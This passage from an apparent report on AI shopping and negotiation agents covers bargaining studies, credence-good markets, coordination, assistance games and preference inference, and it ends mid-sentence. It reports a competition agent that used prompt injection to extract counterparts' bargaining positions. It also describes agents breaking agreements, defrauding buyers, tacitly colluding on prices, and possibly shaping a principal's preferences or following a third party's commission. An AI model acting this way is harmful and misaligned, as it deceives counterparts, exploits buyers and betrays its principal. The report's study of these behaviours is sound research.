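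The 15.4% matters for inferring a seller's intent because those agents had no instructions to cheat. Suppose a buyer's agent believes that one seller in ten is out to exploit it, then finds that an item it bought was missing or overstated. If the simulated rates applied, such a sale would be 2.2 times as likely with a hostile seller as with an ordinary one, and the probability that this seller is hostile would rise from 10% to only 19%. The agent would have good reason to demand proof before its next purchase, but not to conclude that the seller meant to deceive it.

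## Using an inference to predict, trade and coordinate

An agent uses its estimate of what the other side wants to predict how that side would respond to each action the agent could take. It then works out what each response would be worth to its principal and chooses the action with the best expected result.

### From an estimate to an offer

After the seller of the better bicycle asked for $390, the buyer's agent put the seller's floor at $300 with probability 0.33 and at $350 with probability 0.67. Suppose the bicycle is worth $430 to the buyer. The agent thinks a seller with a $300 floor would now accept $370 with probability 0.9 and $330 with probability 0.6, while a seller with a $350 floor would accept $370 with probability 0.75 and would never accept $330.

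| Reply to her $390 | Chance of a sale at that price | Buyer's gain from that sale | Expected gain if a refusal ends the talks | Expected gain if he can still pay $390 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | 1 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Offer $370 | 0.80 | $60 | $48 | $56 |
| Offer $330 | 0.20 | $100 | $20 | $52 |

The agent should offer $370 in either case, but a low offer is much less risky when $390 remains available. An agent that reduced its estimate to the average floor, about $333, would do worse. It might offer $335, which a seller with the more likely floor of $350 would refuse.

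### Trading one term for another

Suppose the two agents have settled the price but not the accessories or the collection day. The lock and lights are worth 7 points to the buyer and 3 to the seller, while the choice of day is worth 3 to the buyer and 7 to the seller. If they split both issues, so that the buyer gets the lock without the lights and they meet on a day halfway between their choices, each side gets 5 points. If the buyer gets all the accessories and the seller chooses the day, each side gets 7. Negotiation researchers call this kind of trade logrolling.

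To propose it, the buyer's agent has to know that the seller cares more about the day than the accessories. But the agent can use that knowledge badly. If it starts from the even split and gives her the day without asking for the lights in return, she gets 8.5 points and the buyer gets 3.5. The total rises from 10 to 12, so the deal looks better by joint welfare even though the buyer is worse off. A tougher agent that knew she would accept anything worth 5 points could ask for all the accessories and a day slightly closer to the buyer's own, leaving her with 5 and him with nearly 8.

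### Knowing what the other side wants without profiting from it

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make such trades. One model, Qwen3-235B, played both the buyer and the seller of a car. The two sides had to settle ten terms: price, delivery, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, servicing and accessories. Randomly drawn weights determined how much each term mattered to each side.

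The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition, giving a ranked list of the other side's priorities to neither agent, one agent or both. They also prompted agents that had the list never to give anything away for free. In the table, 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal contract.

| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Joint welfare | Negotiations without a deal |
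| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Joint welfare was highest when both agents had lists. When only the seller had one, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss is less than two standard errors, so it is safer to conclude that the list didn't help her than that it hurt her. The averages appear to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as zero, joint welfare was about 0.87 when only the seller had a list and 0.95 when neither side did.

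To check whether the agents had taken in the lists, the researchers had a language model read the reasoning each agent wrote before its turns. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important attributes and the right direction. By the middle of the negotiation, informed agents' accuracy was above roughly 0.7. Before any offer, one informed buyer noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual servicing, and concluded that it could push for better terms on the trade-in and the down payment. Since informed agents had the answers in their prompts, their high scores mostly show that they read them. Agents without a list also did better than chance, which is stronger evidence of inference.

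The agents had more trouble with the exchange itself. Sellers tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers moved theirs away from what they thought the seller wanted. When either side made a concession, it usually gained nothing on its own priorities in the same offer. If only one side had a list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

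When the two sides preferred different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got his choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not make up for it on price. On average, their prices differed by less than $1,000 from those in deals where the buyer gave way. In the 123 sedan negotiations examined, the final price depended strongly on the first price anyone proposed and only weakly on how much either side cared about price.

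Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents fill in a template before each offer, naming something to concede, something to demand in return, and a package combining the two. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals reached were no more efficient. In one negotiation, the buyer proposed a sensible trade, offering a 15% down payment for a $7,000 trade-in. The seller replied with another sensible trade that undid the first, offering accessories if the trade-in went back to $5,000.

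Repeating the experiments with DeepSeek-R1 gave similar results for sellers. When only the seller had a list, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. DeepSeek's buyers were more accommodating than Qwen's, and the template again did not clearly improve efficiency.

The instructions may explain part of this. Agents were told that making a deal was important and that any deal above the walk-away point was better than none. The walk-away point was the worst contract within the permitted ranges, so an agent that followed these instructions had little reason to hold out for better terms. Because both sides used the template, the experiment also couldn't show whether an agent would have profited from being the only one to use it.

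### When information helps its holder

In a 2024 study by Yuan Deng and colleagues, cited by Cosentino and colleagues, language models exploited an information advantage in simpler bargaining, where only the price was at stake. Knowledge is easier to use in such bargaining. An agent that knows the seller's floor is $140 can offer $145, but one that knows she cares about Saturday still has to work out what to ask for in exchange.

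The advantage can extend to deals with several terms, judging by a competition that Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues organised (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). In the competition, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents, which then held 180,098 negotiations with one another. The final round covered the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The agent that earned the most points on the two contracts had instructions to prepare thoroughly. It worked out its own priorities and limits, assessed what the other side probably wanted and knew, compared strategies, and kept this reasoning hidden. It also ranked in the 99th percentile for the total value its deals created, and second of all agents for how satisfied its counterparts were.

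This agent's success suggests that a model of the counterparty helps when combined with a plan. But the preparation had several parts, and the competition didn't test them separately.

Another agent, Inject+Voss, used a prompt injection to make its counterparts reveal their bargaining positions. If a counterpart then proposed worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept them. It was among the best at claiming value for itself, but in the bottom 12% for counterparts' satisfaction. In a market with repeat customers or reviews, it could lose more from that dissatisfaction than it gained from the information.

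Vaccaro and colleagues also had GPT-4.5 rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Agents with warmer instructions earned more points overall because they reached agreement more often, but they earned fewer points in the deals they completed. Agents with more dominant instructions earned more points per completed deal. These are correlations, so other features of the instructions may explain part of them.

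It is still uncertain whether newer models would do better in the car negotiation. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 date from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. In Anthropic's marketplace, Opus agents got better prices than Haiku agents, but that experiment didn't vary what the agents knew about each other. Two studies found related weaknesses in models somewhat more recent than those Cosentino and colleagues used.

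### Reading incentives from prices

A rider who takes a noisy bicycle to a repair shop may not know, even afterwards, whether it needed the expensive repair. Economists call services like this credence goods. The rider can still often use the shop's prices to predict what a self-interested mechanic would do.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) gave GPT-5.1 every role in such a market. Four sellers competed for four buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the sellers knew which. The small treatment cost a seller 2 and solved only small problems, while the big one cost 6 and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 to a buyer, and staying out of the market was worth 1.6.

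In one version, sellers had to charge for the treatment they actually gave. If the small treatment is priced at 3 and the big one at 7, a seller earns 1 from either and has no reason to give the wrong one. If the small treatment is priced at 4 instead, the seller earns 2 from it and 1 from the big one, so a selfish seller gives everyone the small one. The buyer then pays 4 for an even chance of getting 10. His expected gain is 1, which is less than he would get by not buying, so he should stay out.

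In single-round markets, sellers without a stated objective charged 4 and 7 on average, and all the buyers entered. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff charged 5 and 9, which gave them equal markups, and no buyers entered. Staying out was defensible, because a seller with equal markups has no reason either to cheat or to be honest, and a buyer who expected the same treatment whatever his problem would gain at most 1 by entering. Entering at 4 and 7 is harder to defend, and fraud was widespread among the sellers who charged those prices.

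In markets that lasted 16 rounds, prices fell, and buyers entered once prices were low enough, regardless of the markups. Experience with particular sellers did not reliably protect buyers. In the version where sellers could also overcharge, buyers facing self-interested sellers earned a total of 160 when they couldn't recognise sellers from earlier rounds and 55 when they could, compared with the 102 they would have earned by staying out. When sellers had no stated objective, being able to recognise them instead raised buyers' total from 103 to 184.

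Rules that help people may not help agents. In earlier laboratory markets with people, requiring sellers to charge for the treatment they gave raised efficiency from 13% to 34%. With GPT-5.1 sellers that had no stated objective, the same rule reduced efficiency from 47% to 9%. A shopping agent could avoid some of these losses by calculating what the seller would earn from each treatment before comparing prices.

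### Keeping a shared plan

Agents can also learn enough about each other to agree on a good plan and then fail to carry it out. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied this in every pairing of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Two agents drew on a shared stock of materials, such as wood and stone, for private projects. In each of four rounds, each agent could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders for any material exceeded the stock, neither scored.

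The researchers used only scenarios that each model could solve alone with full information, so the difficulty had to come from the interaction. Across 720 games, combined orders exceeded the stock in 15.7% of rounds. Where the agents' goals conflicted most, pairs that could talk achieved 63.2% of the best joint score, compared with 18.0% for pairs that couldn't.

Some pairs divided a material equally even though their projects needed different amounts. Others stayed with an early plan that was safe but not the best. After rounds like that, they repeated exactly the same orders 29.2% of the time. Erasing one partner's memory between rounds lowered the share of rounds with the best joint result by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, though Sonnet did slightly better.

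Agents also broke agreements. Sometimes an agent proposed a split, then ignored it when placing its order and calculated a new one. In other cases, an agent abandoned its own accepted proposal after noticing an option that paid it more. A language model that labelled the transcripts found abandoned agreements in 41.7% of the rounds where orders exceeded the stock. Its labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers.

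Pairs were good at repairing obvious failures. After a round in which their orders exceeded the stock, they scored in 83.3% of the next rounds. To test whether more information would prevent the other failures, Yao and colleagues let one pair, Qwen and GPT-5 mini, see each other's projects. Efficiency rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, but the share of rounds with the best joint result did not improve (52.9% before and 50.0% after). The pair made fewer wasteful equal splits, but it repeated poor plans twice as often and abandoned agreements at nearly the same rate. As in the car negotiation, information about the other side improved joint results without leading to the best deal. To prevent broken agreements, an agent could compare its final order with the agreed terms before sending it.

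### Coordinating without messages

When agents want the same outcome, one can infer what another is doing and take on a different part of the work. Suppose a couple's two agents have to buy a bicycle and a child seat, and they can see each other's activity but cannot exchange messages. One agent sees the other open a listing for a child seat. An agent buying the seat would open such a listing in 90% of cases, and an agent buying the bicycle would do so in 20%. If the first agent initially thought the other was equally likely to be buying either item, the probability that it is buying the seat is now 0.82, so the first agent should look for a bicycle.

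Coordination can fail if both agents reason about each other and switch tasks at the same moment. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with Bayesian Delegation. Each agent keeps a probability for each way of assigning all the agents to tasks, including ways in which several agents share a task. It starts by favouring tasks that the team can finish quickly. It then updates the probabilities from the actions everyone can see, using Bayes' rule and a softmax model of choice, and does its own part of the most likely assignment. Because the agents reason from the same public record and ignore their own private intentions, their beliefs tend to converge.

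The test was a simulated kitchen where agents chopped vegetables, put them on plates and delivered the dish. Pairs using Bayesian Delegation needed 35.3 steps on average, compared with 71.1 for pairs in which each agent chose whatever it could finish fastest, without considering the other. Most of this improvement remained when pairs had the same starting beliefs but never updated them by watching their partner. Those pairs needed 37.6 steps, which is too close to 35.3 to rule out chance. Updating mattered more with three agents, who averaged 34.5 steps with it and 41.3 without. A Bayesian agent also helped when its partner was unfamiliar. Paired with a fastest-task agent, it brought the average to 58.9 steps, compared with 71.1 for two fastest-task agents.

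All the agents in the kitchen could see everything and shared the same goal. *ToM2C* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) deals with agents that see only part of their surroundings. Each agent uses the others' positions to estimate what they can see, predicts which targets they will choose, and then decides whom to message. The message contains the sender's prediction of the recipient's goal. In tests where agents had to occupy landmarks or keep moving targets in view, ToM2C achieved higher rewards with less communication than the methods it was compared with. But the agents learned to make these predictions in training that revealed the others' actual goals, which agents from different firms would seldom disclose.

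Asking a language model to predict what its partners will do can help or hurt teamwork. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had three agents deliver food, medicine and security to city districts, and in some runs made them write down what they expected the others to do. Stronger models sometimes coordinated better as a result, while weaker ones often predicted wrongly and interfered with each other. All the models were old, the newest being from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

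### Keeping prices high without an agreement

Competing sellers can also coordinate by predicting each other, at their customers' expense. Economists call this tacit collusion. Suppose two shops sell the same bicycle, which costs each of them $140. One buyer arrives each day and buys from the cheaper shop, or tosses a coin if the prices are equal. Each morning, each shop sets its price at either $170 or $160.

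If both shops charge $170, each earns $15 a day on average. A shop that cuts its price to $160 gets every sale and earns $20 a day until the other shop responds. If the other shop cuts its price the next day and keeps it there, both earn $10 a day from then on. Suppose each shop values tomorrow's earnings at 90% of today's. Staying at $170 is then worth $150 in total. Cutting the price is worth $110 if the other shop responds the next day and $200 if it never does. A shop should therefore keep its price at $170 if it thinks the chance of a response is above 56%. The shops can both stay at $170 without exchanging a message, and the buyer then pays $10 more than if one had cut its price.

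In simulations published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that fairly simple learning algorithms could learn such behaviour by themselves. The algorithms set prices above the competitive level and punished a price cut with a temporary price war. Erlei and Meub cite two studies that observed tendencies towards tacit collusion in language models, one by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) and the other by Sanyukta Deshpande and Sheldon Jacobson (2026). The second study examined markets where sellers choose how much to produce instead of what to charge.

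A shop owner who tells her agent to maximise profit may be pleased with this result. Her agent understood her wishes and predicted its rival well, so the harm to buyers doesn't come from a misreading. Buyers' agents may be able to make such coordination harder by asking for private quotes, which would let a shop cut its price secretly. A rival that loses half its sales anyway would need several days to notice the cut, and the shop would profit from it until then.

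Agents that sell against each other don't always keep prices high. In Erlei and Meub's repeated markets, sellers could give either treatment and charge either price. Buyers who couldn't recognise sellers paid an average of 4.66 to sellers without a stated objective, while people in the earlier laboratory markets had paid 5.35. The agent markets had four sellers, and buyers chose mainly by price, which probably made high prices harder to sustain than they would be between two shops.

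## Learning what one's own principal wants

A shop owner who tells her agent to maximise profit has told it nearly everything it needs to know about what she wants. But when someone asks his agent for a bicycle, it has to infer most of what he wants from the wording of his request, his past purchases and whatever else it knows about him. These sources can conflict about which bicycle to buy.

### Six versions of what somebody wants

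*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could try to follow. Suppose a man writes to his agent, "Buy me the cheapest used bicycle within ten miles." He has always bought racing bicycles, he has a bad back, and he doesn't know that his new route to work includes a steep hill.

| What the agent follows | Meaning | What it buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
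| Instructions | What he says | A child's bicycle for $25 |
| Intentions | What he means | The cheapest adult bicycle in his size that is ready to ride, for $90 |
| Revealed preferences | What his past choices imply he prefers | A racing bicycle for $180 |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and knew the facts | A bicycle with low gears for the hill, for $130 |
| Interests | What is best for him | An upright bicycle that spares his back, for $160, though he would find it dull even if he knew all the facts |
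| Values | What is morally right, as he or his society sees it | The $90 bicycle, but only if the seller can show that it isn't stolen |

Hardly any researchers want an agent to take instructions completely literally. Gabriel illustrates the danger with King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for, and with a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score. The program went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An agent that follows its principal's intentions avoids such results, but it needs a good grasp of language and custom, and the intention itself may rest on a mistake.

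The advantage of revealed preferences is that an agent can observe the choices behind them. But choices are reliable evidence only about situations a person has faced. People also choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they give the future too little weight. And they adapt to their circumstances, so someone who has been poor all his life may have stopped wanting things he could now have. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises similar doubts about systems that learn from clicks, since people click on many links that don't benefit them.

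An agent that follows informed preferences has to correct the choices it observes, so it needs a theory of what counts as a mistake. People with better information may also still want to harm themselves or others. An agent that follows interests avoids some of these problems, because people broadly agree that health, security and friendship are good for them. However, an action such as theft can be in somebody's interest and still be wrong.

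Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these aims, such as John Stuart Mill's rule that people may do as they wish unless they harm others. In a shop, an agent taking a combined approach might buy what the customer intends, use his past choices to infer what he hasn't specified, and refuse stolen goods even if he wants them. It is then hard to decide whose principles to use. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to apply, and proposes defining them as criteria people use in choosing that are not just means to something else. By this definition, a man who buys second-hand because he hates waste is acting on a value, but one who does so to save money for rent is not.

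### Assistance games

An agent cannot observe any of these aims directly, except the literal instruction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this uncertainty part of a formal model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on. The game consists of

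M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

Here *S* is the set of possible states of the world, *Aᴴ* and *Aᴿ* are the actions open to the human and the robot, and *T* gives the probability of each next state after they act. The parameter θ, one of the values in Θ, describes what the human wants, such as the weights a shopper puts on price, comfort and speed. *R* is the reward both receive, given the state, their actions and θ. *P₀* gives the probability of each starting state and each θ, and γ is the discount factor. The human learns θ at the start, but the robot doesn't. They then act in rounds, each seeing what the other does. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

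A robot in this game learns to serve the human's desires without adopting them as its own. If it sees that she wants coffee in the morning, it concludes that it should bring her coffee, whereas a robot that copied her reward function would want to drink some. Since only θ is hidden from the robot, it can also forget most of the history. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's current beliefs about θ.

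The human in this game also has a reason to teach the robot. In the paper's example, an office needs paperclips and staples. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and at first the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose her θ is 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she made one of each instead, her own two items would be worth 0.02 less, but the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50.

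In the equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Making two staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92 × (1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51 of each kind, worth 51 in total. These values are equal at the lower boundary, where θ is 41/92.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared how much a robot learned from such behaviour and from teaching, using a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot learned more from teaching on every measure. It did best when it expected the human to make a moderate amount of error, rather than to move at random or act perfectly. Because the humans were simulated too, the results show what good teaching could achieve without testing how well real people teach.

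### What the writer of an instruction had in mind

In an assistance game, an instruction is an action that, like any other, provides evidence about θ. How much it reveals depends on the circumstances its author had in mind. Inverse reward design, which the same research group introduced in 2017, applies this idea to reward functions that people write for machines. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the method as inferring the true reward function from the one the designer wrote, the decision problem the designer intended it for, and a set of possible alternatives.

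The same reasoning works for a request to a shopping agent. Let *u* be the instruction, *w* what the principal really wants, and *m* the situation he had in mind. Let *V(u, w, m)* be how good the result would be, judged by *w*, if an agent followed *u* to the letter in that situation. With the softmax rule as the model of how he chooses his words, and Bayes' rule to invert it,

P(u | w, m) ∝ exp(β × V(u, w, m))

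P(w | u, m) ∝ P(u | w, m) × P(w)

Suppose the man who wants a bicycle could have written either "the cheapest" or "the cheapest that is safe to ride". His agent assigns a probability of 0.2 to his caring only about price and 0.8 to his also caring about safety. It then finds that the cheapest bicycle has a cracked frame. If he cares only about price, the cracked bicycle has a utility of 3 and the cheapest sound bicycle has a utility of 2. If he also cares about safety, their utilities are 0 and 3.

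If he wrote "the cheapest" after browsing a shop where every bicycle was sound, both wordings would have got him the same bicycle. His wording is then no evidence about whether he cares about safety, and the probability that he cares only about price stays at 0.2. But if he had been browsing a site full of damaged bicycles, a man who cared about safety would have had good reason to mention it. With β = 1, such a man would have written "the cheapest" only 5% of the time, compared with 73% for a man who cared only about price. The probability that he cares only about price therefore rises to 0.79.

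In the first case, the agent should buy the sound bicycle, which has an expected utility of 2.8, compared with 0.6 for the cracked one. In the second, the cracked bicycle is slightly better, at 2.4 compared with 2.2. The right purchase therefore differs between the two cases, even though the instruction is the same. The man in Anthropic's market whose agent bought him the snowboard he already owned had probably never thought to rule that out, so his silence was no evidence that he wanted a second one.

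### When the model of the principal is wrong

Both methods depend on assumptions about the person, and the bicycle example shows that a single assumption can change the result. An agent seldom knows which listings its principal looked at before he wrote to it. If it assumes the wrong site, its calculation leads it to buy the wrong bicycle.

An agent can also misjudge whether its principal is trying to teach it, a kind of error that *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) analyses. A customer might reject an acceptable bicycle with a spot of rust to show that he dislikes rust. An agent that takes this for an ordinary choice will conclude that he would never accept a rusty bicycle. Another customer might skip the same listing because he didn't scroll down far enough, and an agent that expects to be taught will mistake this for a lesson. The best strategies in an assistance game also depend on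 the human and the robot being able to agree on them in advance, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot be programmed to play their part.

A deeper objection is that the principal in the game knows θ from the start and θ never changes. Someone who hasn't ridden for 20 years may not know whether he likes upright bicycles until he has tried a few. His preference forms partly as he chooses, and his agent influences it by deciding which bicycles he sees. If it shows him only racing bicycles, he will learn to compare racing bicycles, and his choices will then seem to confirm that he wanted one. An agent rewarded for satisfying its principal's preferences could gain by shifting them towards ones that are easier to satisfy, and a detailed profile of him would help it do so.

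A modeller can let θ change over time, but the agent then needs a rule for whether to serve the customer's wishes before the purchase or his wishes afterwards. The agent cannot infer that rule from the customer's behaviour. For many purchases the two sets of wishes differ little, and a generous returns policy handles much of the difference. The difference matters more for purchases that shape habits, such as a subscription or a game with paid extras.

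### Showing an agent what one wants, or telling it

These models treat instructions and choices as two kinds of evidence, and an experiment has now compared how well each predicts a person's later choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) recruited adults in the United States through Prolific and had them choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. The participants then had at least a minute to write a prompt telling an AI agent their preferences, with their choices still in view. They then chose from 13 new but similar pairs. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a person's first 13 choices and another copy the person's prompt, and checked how many of the later choices each copy predicted.

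The participants had a reason to take care, since their bonus could depend on lotteries that either copy had picked for them. Of the 296 who finished, Ellis and Huang excluded 6 whose prompts contained nothing useful and 23 who had pasted text into their prompts, which left 267.

| What the agent had | Share of later choices predicted |
| --- | --- |
| No information about the person | 65% |
| The person's choices in two easy questions | 68% |
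| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point advantage of choices over prompts is small, less than half a question out of 13, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance and appeared in both easy and difficult questions. Compared with having no information, a prompt improved the prediction by six points and the full set of choices improved it by nine. Two choices were enough to match a prompt if they came from the harder questions, which reveal more about how people differ than questions where nearly everyone picks the same lottery. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75% correctly, so Claude had little more to extract from them.

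Ellis and Huang attribute the advantage mainly to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. Claude's prompts, written from the same choices and under the same instructions, did about as well as the choices, which shows that text can convey the information. These prompts averaged 1,546 characters and used terms like "expected value" much more often, while people's prompts averaged 239 characters and said more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning. Ellis and Huang also claim that the gap nearly closes when a person's prompt resembles Claude's, but their figures support this less strongly. The average absolute difference between the two predictions falls from about 16 points when the person's prompt is unlike Claude's to about 8 when it has the same meaning, and the trend is not significant at the 5% level.

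Choices had the greatest advantage over prompts for people whose decisions were hardest to explain. Many people prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. This is a reversal under expected utility theory, economists' standard account of rational choice, because dividing both chances by four should not change which option a person prefers. Prompts and choices were about equally accurate for participants who showed no such reversals, but each reversal lowered the accuracy of prompts by about four points and that of choices by under three. People with complicated preferences have more to explain in a prompt, while their choices reflect those preferences whether or not they can describe them.

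Participants were poor judges of which agent understood them better. The agent based on their choices made better predictions for 46% of them, the agent based on their prompt did for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When participants had to entrust their decisions to one agent, 56% of those without a tie picked the better one, which is not significantly more than half. That comparison included about 195 people, so it could have missed a modest ability to tell which agent was better. Most participants picked the agent they believed was at least as good as the other. Those who picked the prompt-based agent thought it was more accurate, but on average it was less accurate.

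### From lotteries to shopping

Preferences are harder to infer from shop purchases than from the lottery choices. A lottery consists of a few prizes and their probabilities, all on display, and the later questions closely resembled the earlier ones. A shopper may be choosing a bicycle, which has dozens of features, after last buying a snowboard. Past purchases also depend on what was in stock, who the item was for and whether the buyer noticed the alternatives.

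Some wishes hardly show up in choices. The Prolific worker who never recorded audio could say so in a few words, while an agent watching the same worker would have to see them skip several well-paid recording tasks before it could guess. Words are probably the better source for firm rules like this and for new circumstances such as a bad back. Choices seem likely to be the better source for trade-offs. Few people could say how many dollars a lighter frame is worth to them, but their choices between a few well-chosen pairs of bicycles would give a rough answer. Choices should also be more valuable when products have many features, because such products are harder to describe, provided the agent can find enough relevant choices.

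The experiment also counted a prediction as correct when it matched what the person later chose, which measures revealed preference. But someone who learned that his choices contradicted each other might want to change some of them, and an agent that reproduced his old pattern would then repeat his mistakes. Ellis and Huang note that evaluation becomes harder when people's statements and choices diverge for such reasons, for example when somebody says he wants to save but keeps spending.

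### Instructions for a car negotiation

People also differ in how well they instruct an agent when the goal is clear. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had each participant write a "strategic playbook" for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it. The seller could get $18,000 for the car elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar one for $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over $4,000. All participants had the same information and the same goal of getting as much of that money as possible. They saw good and bad examples of playbooks and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. Each participant's bonus was the average gain of their two agents divided by 1,000, so an even split in both roles paid $2.

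Agents using each playbook then bargained with agents using other participants' playbooks. In a separate part of the study, people bargained over the same car in person. *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, reports that the most common result between people was an even split. Results varied more between agents. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated shoppers, puts the increase in variance at 16.5%, with 299 participants in the agent market and 304 in the human one. It also reports that even splits made up about 35% of deals between people and 14% between agents. eLLMo has a commercial interest in the conclusion that instructions matter.

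Bronevetsky's notes attribute 73% of the variation between agents' results to the individuals behind them. Measured traits such as demographics, personality and negotiating experience explained about 17%, and the wording of the playbooks, converted into numbers, explained 63%. These figures overlap, so they can't be added together. Each author wrote one playbook per role, so a consistent effect of the author is also a consistent effect of the text. The 73% therefore shows that some playbooks reliably beat others.

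The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) defines "machine fluency" as the ability to instruct an agent so that it effectively pursues one's own objective. Because everyone had the same objective, differences in taste cannot explain who earned more. But writing good instructions takes knowledge of bargaining as well as skill with language models, so the measure combines the two. For example, someone who opens too low in person may tell an agent to do the same. The gender differences suggest that the measure reflects more than bargaining skill, because they ran in opposite directions when people bargained in person and when agents bargained for them. According to eLLMo, women did worse than men when selling in person, while their selling agents did better than men's.

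Skill at instructing agents could become a new source of inequality if people who have it regularly gain at the expense of those who don't. Imas and colleagues found that better models did little to change the spread in people's outcomes. Helping people write their instructions might change it more. In Anthropic's market, Claude interviewed people first, so they didn't have to write a strategy themselves, and asking for aggressive bargaining had no clear effect of its own. That market differed from Imas and colleagues' study in too many ways to show that the interviews were the reason.

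### Between the wording and the wish

Developers have to decide how far their models should go beyond what a user wrote. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. OpenAI, in its Model Spec, similarly asks its models to respect the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter. If a man asks for the cheapest bicycle, buying the $25 child's bicycle takes him too literally, while buying the $160 upright one because it is good for his back is too liberal, since he wanted something cheap and didn't ask for health advice. The agent could buy the $90 bicycle and mention the hill.

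Such guidance leaves open what to do when a person's words and past choices point to different purchases, and models differ here. The two copies of Claude in the lottery experiment disagreed in 25% of cases. When Ellis and Huang gave Claude both the prompt and the choices, it followed the prompt in 67% of those cases. GPT-5.4 followed the prompt in 49% of the cases where its own copies had disagreed. Ellis and Huang suggest that Anthropic's training gives more weight to users' stated goals, but they compared finished models, so other differences between the models could explain the gap.

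Claude's deference to the prompt was not obviously a good policy for lotteries. Each question had only two options, so whenever the two copies disagreed, exactly one was right. The choices came out three points ahead overall, which means they gave the right answer in about 56% of the disagreements. Always following the choices would therefore have beaten always following the prompt. For shopping, it would make more sense to decide which source to follow based on the kind of statement. An agent should keep to "never record audio" even if its principal once accepted a recording task. But it should give "I don't mind paying for quality" little weight if three years of receipts show the principal buying the cheapest option. When neither source is clearly better and the purchase is hard to undo, asking the principal a short question may resolve what the agent can't infer.

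## How an agent comes to misread or misrepresent its principal

An agent may not follow even a clear instruction. Someone who asks for the cheapest bicycle may get an expensive one because his agent knows he is rich, or because the company that runs the agent earns a commission on it. His agent may also understand him perfectly but tell the seller he wants something else. In recent experiments and user reports, such failures come from what the agent knows about its principal, the conversation between the two, the interests of third parties, and limits that the agent stops following as it works.

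### When the profile outweighs the instruction

People give agents access to their email, calendars and accounts so that the agents can make choices that suit them. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this access can also lead an agent to act against a request.

In each run, an agent recommended five flights from Denver to Chicago, five health insurance plans or five doctoral programmes in computer science. It searched a fixed list of 200 options, so every user faced the same prices. The 32 invented users were all called Alex and covered every combination of five traits: rich or poor, in a senior or a junior job, healthy or chronically ill, settled or in upheaval, and living in a rich or a poor neighbourhood. In each request, the user made a neutral remark, such as "I need to make a decision soon", and either stated no preference, asked for the cheapest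 option, asked for the best, or set a firm limit such as "Under $200". With 13 models and 14 levels of access to personal information, there were about 325,000 runs.

The researchers measured the gap

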